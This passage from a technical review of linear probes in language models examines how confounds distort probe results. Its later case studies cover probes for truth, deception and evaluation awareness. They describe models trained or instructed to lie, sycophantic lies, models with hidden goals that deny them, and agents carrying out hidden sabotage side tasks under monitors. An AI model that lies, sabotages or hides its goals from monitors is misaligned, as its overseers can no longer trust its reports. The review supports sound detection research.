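| Target shift | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third score gives food three times as much weight as service and still has an AUROC of 0.99. It misranks only pairs in which one review praises just the service and the other praises just the food, and such pairs are rare at this agreement rate. Leakage can't distinguish the second score from the third because it depends only on the ranking of the reviews, not on the size of the differences between their scores. Of these measures, only the confound shift shows the size of food's contribution.

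### Checking the edits

The quality of the confound shift depends on the quality of the edits. Crowd workers had already rewritten the restaurant reviews for the original CEBaB dataset. For the biographies, Klein had a language model swap pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. For the Amazon reviews, the same model added or removed the confound while keeping the meaning, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails", or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

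Two language models then judged each pair without being told which text was edited or what the edit was supposed to change. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the confound had changed, the target had not, nothing else major had changed and the text was still fluent. In the Amazon settings, Klein used a word list to check the confound and also required both models to agree that the opinion was equally strong in both versions.

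CEBaB comes with human labels, so Klein could test the judges on 529 of its pairs, chosen to over-represent failed edits. By the human labels, 94% of the edits the judges accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. Klein also planted errors in Amazon reviews and biographies that had already passed. At most 10% of the reversed opinions and 18% of the changes in an opinion's strength got past both judges. Small factual changes usually got through, but the rules allowed those.

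The negation edits were the least accurate. Two additional language models classified 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as wrong, mostly because adding a negation had weakened the opinion. No person has checked the Amazon or biography edits.

Rewriting a text might also shift a probe's score regardless of what the rewrite changes. To test this, Klein made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. The median absolute shift was between 0.01 and 0.06. In the restaurant setting, this comparison slightly favors the main result, because the placebo edits were smaller than the crowd workers' rewrites.

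### Equal accuracy and unequal sensitivity

The table gives the range of confound shifts on Qwen, among the probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best.

| Confound edited | Agreement 0.5 | Agreement 0.7 | Agreement 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food opinion | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Gender | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Negation | −0.06 to 0 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
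| First person | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

Klein also applied a stricter criterion, under which a probe counts as equivalent to the best one only if the 90% interval for the difference in AUROC lies entirely within 0.01 of zero. At an agreement rate of 0.9, nine restaurant probes on Qwen passed, and their food shifts ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. On Gemma, eight passed, with shifts from 0.25 to 0.63. In the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent, and changing a person's gender moved their occupation score by 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap between surgeons and nurses.

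A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 for service may still have its output move most of the way to the other class when only the remarks about the food change. The conflict scores, computed on unedited text, confirm this. They ranged from 0.44 to 0.69 among the near-best restaurant probes on Qwen, so some probes ranked the conflict cases worse than chance.

Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't reliably reduce sensitivity to the confound. At an agreement rate of 0.9, the rank correlation between AUROC and confound shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings and models, so more accurate probes were sometimes more sensitive to the confound and sometimes less. Checking that the score responds to the target doesn't rule out this sensitivity either. Every near-best restaurant probe responded about fully to edits of the service opinion, with target shifts between 0.84 and 1.19, but their food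 shifts ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

The two Amazon settings separate the correlation in the training sample from the correlation in ordinary text. Negation is far more common in negative reviews than in positive ones, while self-reference is about equally common in both (66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones). When Klein made each confound agree with sentiment 90% of the time, probes still depended on self-reference at least as much as on negation. The median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for self-reference and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

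Part of that difference comes from removing the negation itself. Even after uncorrelated training, the probe rated reviews as slightly more negative once a negation was removed, probably because "bad" is harsher than "not good". This lowers the negation shifts. Measured as an increase over uncorrelated training, the two ranges are much closer, at 0.11 to 0.16 and 0.09 to 0.11. Either way, a researcher has to check whether a confound is correlated with the target in the probe's training sample, even if the two are unrelated in general.

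How well the results at 0.9 apply to probes trained on unaltered data depends on the dataset. In the original biographies, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women, so 0.9 is realistic. In CEBaB, the corresponding figures are 80% and 73%. A probe trained on the unaltered restaurant reviews would probably have food shifts between those in the middle and right-hand columns of the table, which is still large but smaller than 0.54 to 0.83. For self-reference, 0.9 is only a stress test.

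### What uncorrelated training removes

Training at an agreement rate of 0.5 removed nearly all of the systematic shift in the biographies and both Amazon settings, where the near-best probes on both models moved by at most 0.08 of the class gap in either direction. The network, the test texts and the kinds of probe were all the same, which supports the conclusion that the training correlation had caused the shift.

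The restaurant reviews were harder. On Qwen, the near-best probes still shifted by up to 0.28, and an average shift close to zero could hide large changes that cancelled out. The median average shift was 0.07, but the median absolute shift was 0.25. Praising the food raised the service score of some reviews and lowered that of others, typically by about a quarter of the class gap. These errors are tolerable when averaging scores over many reviews, but not when measuring what one reviewer thought of the service.

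A likely reason is that the two directions overlap, which balancing the data doesn't change. Klein got the cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 mentioned at the start by comparing the direction that separates good from bad service with the direction that separates good from bad food among reviews with the same service opinion. For probes that use the difference between class averages, Klein also used the measured directions to predict the food shifts after uncorrelated training. The predictions were off by 0.11 on average, which is accurate enough to show that overlap matters but not to replace the edits.

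Logistic regression avoided most of the overlap. With the layer and penalty that Klein chose on development data, the probe had a food shift of 0.13 on Qwen and about 0 on Gemma in the one training sample reported. Logistic regression can find a direction that largely avoids food if the service signal along that direction is strong enough.

Klein then simulated a case where it isn't. The artificial representations had 256 numbers, two directions with a chosen overlap, and noise that was stronger in some directions than in others. With no overlap, the confound shift rose from about 0 at an agreement rate of 0.5 to about 0.75 at 0.9. When the training data were uncorrelated, increasing the overlap raised the shift by 0.83 to 0.87, and this time logistic regression was affected like the other probes. The probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.03, so a researcher who looked only at decodability would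 hardly have noticed the problem.

The experiment favors balancing because every probe was trained on 2,000 reviews, whatever the agreement rate. The uncorrelated samples therefore contained 1,000 conflict cases, while those with an agreement rate of 0.9 contained 200. A researcher with only 200 conflict cases can't build a balanced sample of 2,000. They could downsample to a balanced set of 400 reviews, but Klein's results don't show how well a probe trained on so few would do.

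### Choosing a probe by its conflict cases

Klein tested a less demanding option for such a researcher. It trains many probes on the correlated data and chooses among them using the conflict cases in a separate development set. This requires confound labels but no edits. The table shows the confound shift of the chosen probe after training at 0.9.

| Setting | Model | Highest AUROC | Best on conflict cases | Best on conflict cases, erased probes included |
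|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Food | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Gender | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negation | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| First person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| First person | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The erased probes in the last column are logistic regressions. Before training them, Klein used only the training sample to estimate the directions of the confound's average effect within each target class, then deleted those directions, much as TC-LEACE does. Whenever conflict cases were available to select on, the selected probe was an erased one.

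The average drop in AUROC was small, at most 0.012 when the choice was among the ordinary probes and at most 0.007 when it also included the erased ones. There seems to be little reason not to choose probes this way when confound labels exist.

It doesn't completely remove the dependence on the confound, however. On Qwen, the score from the best choice for the restaurant reviews still shifted by a third of the class gap when only the food changed. Choosing by low leakage was less reliable, and in the negation setting it picked ordinary probes with slightly larger shifts than the default. This may be because leakage doesn't measure how much a score depends on the confound.

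### Correlated concepts in generated sentences

Natural reviews limit what a researcher can control. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this by generating their texts from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds each sentence through random choices. They produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each for four concepts:

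- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The rules that built the sentence also determine these labels, so nobody had to annotate it.

The researchers correlated positive sentiment with science in the training data by oversampling positive science sentences. They trained a separate logistic regression probe for each value, such as "past tense" or "science", on the middle layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each probe on equal numbers of examples with and without its value. In the test sentences, the concepts were uncorrelated. The researchers scored each probe by the correlation between its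 output and the true label, and also averaged the scores over the four concepts.

The probes' scores stayed about level up to a training correlation of 0.5 and fell beyond it. The researchers repeated the experiment with past tense and passive voice, and again found a sharp drop when the correlation reached 0.9. They also tested several kinds of sparse autoencoder, which learn features without concept labels. The probes did better than these up to a correlation of 0.9, usually by a wide margin. One autoencoder variant, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, kept a steady score even at a stated correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues concluded that, with the best method, correlated concepts may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete.

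### Why the generated sentences look more reassuring

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with restaurant probes that shift by most of the gap between classes when the agreement rate is 0.9. Putting both experiments on the same scale partly resolves the conflict. The conversion is exact for Klein's data but only approximate for Mueller's, where science and positive sentiment are not binary properties with evenly split classes.

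| Agreement rate | Correlation | Klein's edits (Qwen, near-best probes) | Mueller's generated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Almost no net shift, except up to 0.28 for food | Reference score |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Up to 0.14, except up to 0.54 for food | Not tested |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | Not tested | About the same score |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Up to 0.42, except up to 0.89 for food | Not tested |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | Not tested | Sharp drop |

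Klein found the largest effects at a correlation of 0.8, and Mueller tested no correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. Both found fairly small effects at moderate correlations, except for the food opinion.

The measures also differ in sensitivity. For the earlier score T + aN, the correlation with T is 1/√(1 + a²) on test data where T and N are unrelated and balanced, and the confound shift is a.

| Confound shift (a) | Correlation with the target |
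|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 0.83 | 0.77 |

A probe can therefore move by a quarter of the class gap in response to the confound and lose only 0.03 on Mueller's measure, which would look nearly flat on a graph. Averaging over four concepts, only two of which are correlated in training, flattens the line further, although the researchers also plot science and positive sentiment separately.

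They also checked that each probe was highly accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. The score T + 0.6N would pass this check even though it depends on N. It can classify T perfectly, and because T and N are unrelated in the test data, its classifications match N half of the time. Confound edits on the generated sentences would show how much the probes depend on the correlated concept, and a grammar makes such edits easy.

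The texts probably matter too. In the generated sentences, words such as "scientist" mark the domain and words such as "brilliant" mark the sentiment, so the network may well store the two concepts in fairly separate directions. In a restaurant review, the same adjectives can describe both the soup and the waiter. The food setting's persistent shifts after uncorrelated training didn't appear in Klein's Amazon and biography settings, whose texts fall somewhere between these two cases.

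Finally, it is unclear how strong the strongest correlations in the generated data were. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers oversampled positive sentences within science and left sentiment uniform in the other domains, so a third of the sentences outside science are positive. Even if every science sentence is positive, the correlation is then only about 0.58 when science makes up a quarter of the data, and it can't exceed 0.82 for any proportion of science sentences. The settings labelled 0.9 and 1 must have used some other scheme or had weaker correlations than labelled. If they were weaker, the probes began to fail at weaker correlations than the graphs show, and the autoencoder whose score held steady at the setting labelled 1 still had examples that separated the two concepts.

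### Changing one feature moves several concepts

The second half of Mueller's experiment tested the network's output instead of the probe's, using features from the sparse autoencoders rather than the probes' directions. Most of these features were informative about only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features and usually took about ten to recover well. This suggests that changing the feature for science should not affect tense or sentiment.

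The researchers tested this by steering. For each concept value, they picked the feature that correlated most with it, set that feature to five times its largest activation in the training data, and ran the remaining layers. They then used a second set of probes, trained on uncorrelated sentences, to read all the concepts from the network's last layer.

Steering moved the intended concept, but it usually moved others too. The researchers computed a selectivity score, which is the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on every value of the other three concepts. (This is unrelated to selectivity in control tasks.) The average scores for three kinds of autoencoder on the two models ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. Because the denominator adds up seven to nine effects, a score of 0.84 means that the average unintended effect is only about 15% as large as the intended one. At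 0.25 it is about half as large, which is a serious side effect for someone who wants to change just one concept.

The side effects arose because each feature affected several concepts by itself, not because features interfered with each other. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. The training correlation did not explain the side effects either, because the pattern was similar for autoencoders trained at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. When the researchers chose features by their estimated influence on the last-layer probes, the effects grew and selectivity became slightly worse.

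The result may not generalize. Five times the largest normal activation is a strong intervention, which could disturb the network in ways that ordinary inputs don't. The researchers also measured most of the effects with probes on the last layer, which can have the same problems as any other probe. But the result does show that a feature which detects only one concept doesn't necessarily control only that concept.

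### Setting the correlation in the network's own training

Klein and Mueller's group varied the data used to train the probe or the autoencoder but did not change the language model. In the earlier *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy varied the data used to train the network itself to find out whether a network represents a property only if its task requires it.

The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large collection of sentence pairs, the researchers took the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs can't use tense to tell the answers apart, because tense never varies. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large random sample in which tense did vary. They repeated the experiment with the grammatical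 number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object.

Then they probed both networks on new past- and present-tense sentences. For one recurrent network, probes identified the tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-only training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Across four network designs and three properties, accuracy never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points between the two versions. The past-only data contained a few present-tense verbs, since the automatic tense labels matched the standard ones on only 89% of sentences, but these are unlikely to explain such similar scores.

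Much of the information came from the networks' initial, pretrained word embeddings. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, tense accuracy in that recurrent network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%. Even then, accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense had varied during training.

A last experiment used artificial strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted a "c" further along in some of them. They varied what the "c" was related to, from nothing to the correct answer. Probes detected the "c" well above chance in every version, even when it was random noise. Smaller networks kept less of this information, so spare capacity seems to partly explain why networks keep it.

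These networks were tiny by current standards and learned one narrow task. A modern language model predicts all kinds of text, and few properties are irrelevant to that. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about which properties a language model will represent, but the gap they exposed between what a probe can read and what a network needs has also been found in much larger models. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on true and false statements, removing 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily changed the probe's output by about 24%. Removing features that the model's answer also depended on changed the probe's output by 5%, but it changed far more answers. The probe still gave some guidance about which features affected the answers. When the researchers picked features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, taking into account how active they were, removing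 them flipped 17.6% of the answers, against 6.1% for features picked by the probe's weights alone.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a starker case from a study of a Gemma model and the realization effect, a pattern in how people take risks after gains and losses. A linear probe could read the relevant condition from the model's activations, but steering along that representation did not control the model's choices. The paper leaves open whether this result is specific to numerical answers, to this effect or to Gemma.

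### Confounds that nobody named

In all these experiments, the researcher chose the confound. That makes the correlation measurable, but it also means that a small shift for one confound doesn't show how large the shift would be for another. A service probe could be unaffected by the food and still respond to the restaurant's prices. Klein tested two confounds separately on the same Amazon reviews, but a probe trained on real data may be affected by several at once.

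*Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that equal class sizes don't prevent this. Its linear probes, trained on equal numbers of examples with and without a concept, often had high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept without being necessary for it. For comparison, the paper includes deliberately misaligned probes, trained using 50 negative examples to detect those features.

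Generated sentences reduce the number of confounds the researchers haven't identified, because the grammar contains only what they put there. For the same reason, these sentences can't show which confounds are present in ordinary text. The test sentences also come from the same grammar as the training sentences, so a probe could do well by learning which words the grammar uses for each concept. Ruling that out would require a test with new vocabulary or on sentences written by people.

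Natural text sometimes can't be edited cleanly. Klein tried a fourth dataset, of online comments labelled for toxicity, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the confound. The edits replaced the group with another, such as Christians or straight people. Both judges accepted only 13% of these swaps, and 29% of swaps in the other direction, mostly because changing the group also changed a claim about it. If a comment says that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, replacing "gay" with "straight" describes a different event. The comments that pass the filter are those where the group's identity matters least to the writer's point, so a probe's response to them may not predict its response to the rest.

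## Case studies: probes for correctness, truth, deception and evaluation awareness

Some researchers want to use probes to detect when a language model's answer is probably wrong, when the model is lying, or when it has recognized a safety test and might behave differently elsewhere. In most available training data, each of these targets is correlated with something simpler. Wrong answers are concentrated in questions about recent events, lies follow an instruction to lie, and test questions have a recognizable format.

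### Correctness and the training cutoff

Published probes often predict with 80–90% accuracy whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether such probes detect anything that can't be predicted from the question alone. A model can rarely answer questions about events after its training cutoff, the date on which its training data end. If a test set combines well-known older facts with recent events, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label, and a probe can score well by detecting recent dates.

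Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, therefore adds questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff. One is about who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). The answer was probably in the training data, but a small model is likely to get it wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, correctly answered 62.2% of the 143 well-known questions, 33.3% of the 153 obscure ones and 19.5% of the 488 post-cutoff ones.

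The probe read the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Kazei trained it once on all questions and once on only pre-cutoff questions, where the cutoff can't help the probe. Kazei also trained four classifiers without access to the hidden state. One used counts of words and word pairs, and another used numeric features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. A third added the question's subject area, and the fourth added its category, which indicates roughly how hard the question is.

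The agreement rates in this table follow from the published counts. Gains are percentage points over the best result without the hidden state.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between "correct" and "pre-cutoff" | 68% | 83% | 93% |
| Probe accuracy, all questions | 82.4% | 89.7% | 94.3% |
| Gain from the hidden state | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Probe accuracy, pre-cutoff only | 84.8% | 91.2% | 85.2% |
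| Gain from the hidden state | 3.0 | 5.1 | 4.4 |

The obscure questions weakened the correlation much less for Llama than for Qwen. Llama answered 81% of the pre-cutoff questions correctly and only one of the 488 post-cutoff ones, which left 58 conflict cases out of 784. Predicting "correct" for every pre-cutoff question and "incorrect" for every post-cutoff one would be right 93% of the time, nearly as often as the probe. The conflict cases depend on which questions the model answers correctly, so a benchmark that separates the two labels for one model may not separate them for another.

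The gains among pre-cutoff questions are also uncertain. Kazei repeated the analysis on 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The average gain was 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Gemma, and both ranges included zero. Llama's average gain was 11.4 points, but resampling individual questions, with a simpler baseline and a fixed layer, gave an interval of −2.0 to 8.5 points. Even with shuffled labels, the average gain was 0.6 points, because the analysis picks the best layer.

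On two existing question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's hidden state added 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Llama refuses many of these questions, and the analysis counts a refusal as incorrect, so the probe might have been detecting refusals. When Kazei dropped the refused questions, Llama's gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. A larger Qwen model gained only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from a stage of Llama's training that taught the model to refuse questions it would get wrong. That is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways.

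These are baselined scores. The large gains are good evidence that the hidden state contains information beyond the question's text, but a gain near zero doesn't show that the hidden state adds nothing.

On ConfabQA, the hidden state was better at distinguishing refusals from wrong answers. It added 7.4 points for Qwen, 16.3 for Gemma and 2.2 for Llama. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on post-cutoff questions, so Kazei also compared them only with wrong answers to post-cutoff questions. The gain rose to 9.6 points.

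This signal may be little more than the first word of the answer. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe worked best on the final layer, from which the model computes its next word, and the ten words most closely aligned with the probe's direction were all versions of "as". None of the four baselines included the model's next-word probabilities. Adding them would show whether the probe detects anything about missing knowledge beyond the choice of opening.

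### Truth, polarity and plausibility

True sentences tend to be more plausible as text than false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Marks and Tegmark separated the two properties using short factual statements, some of them negated. "Paris is not in Japan", for example, is true but ends in an unlikely word. They also collected text that made no factual claim and labelled it by whether its last word was likely. Probes trained on those labels generally did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, especially where truth and likelihood were unrelated or opposed, so plausibility alone couldn't explain how well their truth probes worked.

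Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that existing truth probes failed on negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). Let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let P be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes a direction for T with one for the product TP, because the two are identical when P is always 1. Its score is T + aTP for some a. On negated statements this equals (1 − a)T, so the probe ranks them backwards if a is greater than 1. Adding negated statements to the training data makes T and TP uncorrelated.

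Later work considered more kinds of statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs joined by "and", but less well on pairs joined by "or". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a truth probe should also abstain on statements that are neither true nor false, which an ordinary two-class probe can't do.

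*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to false claims that people of an earlier era believed, and warns that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. It also finds that the direction separating these claims from other falsehoods is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, which suggests that the two signals are at least distinct.

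### Truth and the answer the task calls for

A truth probe can also pick up what the model is supposed to say instead of what is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates the two with a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report that bit if the user is an ally and the opposite bit if the user is a rival. The prescribed answer therefore matches the true bit only on ally trials. The model replies with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes each time, so a probe can't succeed by reading the letter the model is about to output.

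Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial tested. A probe for the true bit, trained only on ally trials, then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. On rival trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The two labels match on ally trials, so the training data can't distinguish a truth probe from a prescribed-answer probe, and the low AUROC doesn't establish that the model learned to hide the truth.

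When Jayabahu trained a linear probe on ally and rival trials together, the AUROC for the true bit was 1.000 in all three runs, so the true bit was still linearly decodable. The probe couldn't have achieved this by detecting only the user's role and the prescribed answer, because the true bit is the XOR of the two, which a linear probe can't compute from them. The mixed training set was also about twice as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

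Testing on more ally trials wouldn't have exposed the problem. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie instead of training it to. Two probes on this model classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The main weakness is that the secret bit appears in the prompt, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it. To check this, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit from a comparison, such as which of two queues held more items. In the reward-trained Gemma, whose prompt stated the bit, a probe could decode it from layer 4. In an instructed Gemma that had to infer the bit, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1.000. This makes direct copying unlikely in that case, but none of the models tested lied reliably about an inferred bit. The model also may not use the decoded direction, since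 adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a less artificial version of the problem with Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and ethics, worked well on the others. The researchers then placed true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and counted the true statements as lies, because they violated the user's request. On these statements, the AUROC of the earlier probes fell to about 0.55.

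Under this labelling, a probe would have scored close to 0 if it tracked objective truth and close to 1 if it tracked the user's expectation. The probes apparently tracked neither consistently. Training on all the datasets together restored high scores on each, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But a direction that works on all of them has to rank true statements one way in ordinary text and the opposite way after the "dishonest person" prompt, so it seems closer to honesty towards the user than to truth.

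### Deception and the instruction to deceive

Researchers often train a deception probe by giving a model honest instructions in half of the examples and deceptive instructions in the other half. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes this way in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) and reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on other cases of strategic deception.

The instruction is an obvious confound. If a model never lies under the honest instruction and lies 80% of the time under the deceptive one, "received a deceptive instruction" and "lied" agree in 90% of examples, the same rate as in the restaurant reviews. To test whether the instruction alone was enough for probes to separate the two conditions, Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't state the secret bit and so couldn't be lies. Probes still separated the two instructions.

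The conflict cases are the trials in which a model disobeys. Among rival trials under a deceptive instruction, Jayabahu checked whether the probes distinguished lies from other answers. Only two test sets had at least 25 of each, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. This is very little data, but it doesn't suggest that the probes consistently tracked lying.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) interprets a similar dependence more favourably. The choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance and the choice of training data only 2.5%. The paper concludes that such probes capture the intent to deceive rather than the topic of the lie. The small effect of training data is evidence against the topic explanation. But a probe that responded to the wording of an instruction would also depend heavily on the prompt, so the result can't show whether the probes detect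 intent or wording.

Sycophantic models can lie without being instructed to. Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user and the answer that user preferred. They counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. Each lie had a matched control with the same question and biography but a different preferred answer, in which the model kept its original answer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of only 0.62 on these lies in the chat version of the 70B model and 0.74 in the base version. They worked much better once the training data included sycophantic lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests probes across spontaneous and instructed deception, and reports that success at detecting deception doesn't always come with success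 at controlling it.

### A large balanced dataset of falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoided the question of intent by defining their target as a statement that the model believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 transcripts with equal numbers of honest and false final responses, controlled for transcript length and number of messages, and limited how many transcripts could come from any one source.

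Many transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" after an honest or deceptive reply, followed by "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is honest after an honest reply and dishonest after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the answer word alone nor the earlier deception alone predicts whether the final answer is honest. In testing, the researchers often scored the same transcript with each answer and subtracted one score from the other. The subtraction cancels any effect of the topic or role-play that is the same for both scores.

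They tested the probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task, such as sabotage, during ordinary work. On 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agents' visible actions scored 0.977, so those actions contained almost all the information needed for this test.

These agents had been instructed to misbehave, so a probe could again score well by detecting the instruction alone. The researchers therefore labeled as negative every step before an agent first acted on its side task, along with every step by agents that had no side task. A probe that detected only the instruction would wrongly flag those early steps. But all steps from the first such action onward were labeled positive, so a probe could still score better by combining the presence of the instruction with how far the work had progressed.

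The most informative control used models trained to have hidden goals. Two of these models denied having a particular goal, but one of them did have it and was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, so topic, role-play and instructions in the text couldn't separate the lies from the honest denials. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on data like the training set, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

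That result rules out an explanation based only on the visible text. The probe could have detected the lie, or merely that one of the models had encountered the goal during training. Comparing each model's denial of the goal with its admission would help distinguish these possibilities, because the model is equally familiar with the goal in both cases.

### High AUROC and false alarms

A probe with an AUROC close to 1 can still miss many lies or raise many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification by agents that use tools. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With one that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. A broader detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% when 2% of neutral turns were flagged.

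The false-positive rate is per turn, whereas the detection rate is per run. If errors on different turns were independent, an honest run of 20 neutral turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% threshold. The errors probably aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but an operator would need to measure it on whole runs.

Google's Gemini produced the test runs, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. GLM had not decided to deceive anyone, so the probe can't have detected Gemini's intent directly and must have used information GLM extracted from the transcripts. This may be adequate for auditing, but a text-only classifier would be a natural baseline.

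### Evaluation awareness and the choice of prompt

Several studies have examined whether a model's activations represent the fact that it is being tested. The probe is typically the direction given by the difference between average activations on prompts explicitly identified as evaluations and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that this method doesn't specify which words should identify a prompt as an evaluation.

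Noël wrote six evaluation wrappers and six deployment wrappers, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text inside each wrapper, so any difference between the resulting directions had to come from the wrappers. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees.

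27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wrappers, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation wrapper and 31.5% was specific to the deployment wrapper. The average cosine of 0.375 includes pairs of directions that have one wrapper in common. The variance percentages suggest a cosine of only about 0.27 for pairs with no wrapper in common.

The choice of wrappers also changed how probe scores appeared to vary with model size. Researchers often score each model by how far the AUROC lies from 0.5 at its best layer, then compare models of different sizes. On four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël held the evaluation wrapper fixed and changed only the deployment wrapper. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one deployment wrapper, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Across all 36 wrapper pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.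 The correlations of opposite signs reported by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) both fell within this range.

More test questions wouldn't solve this, because different wrappers rank the models differently. Noël estimates that a study needs about nine wrapper pairs to rank models reliably, if the true differences between models are as large as the published ones suggest. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in their scores on Qwen2.5. That estimate rests on four models, and the figures varied considerably in two other families.

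### Test sets that differ in format

Holding the task text fixed when building a direction doesn't remove confounds from the test set. Noël's 400 test prompts came from earlier studies. The evaluation prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts were real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993.

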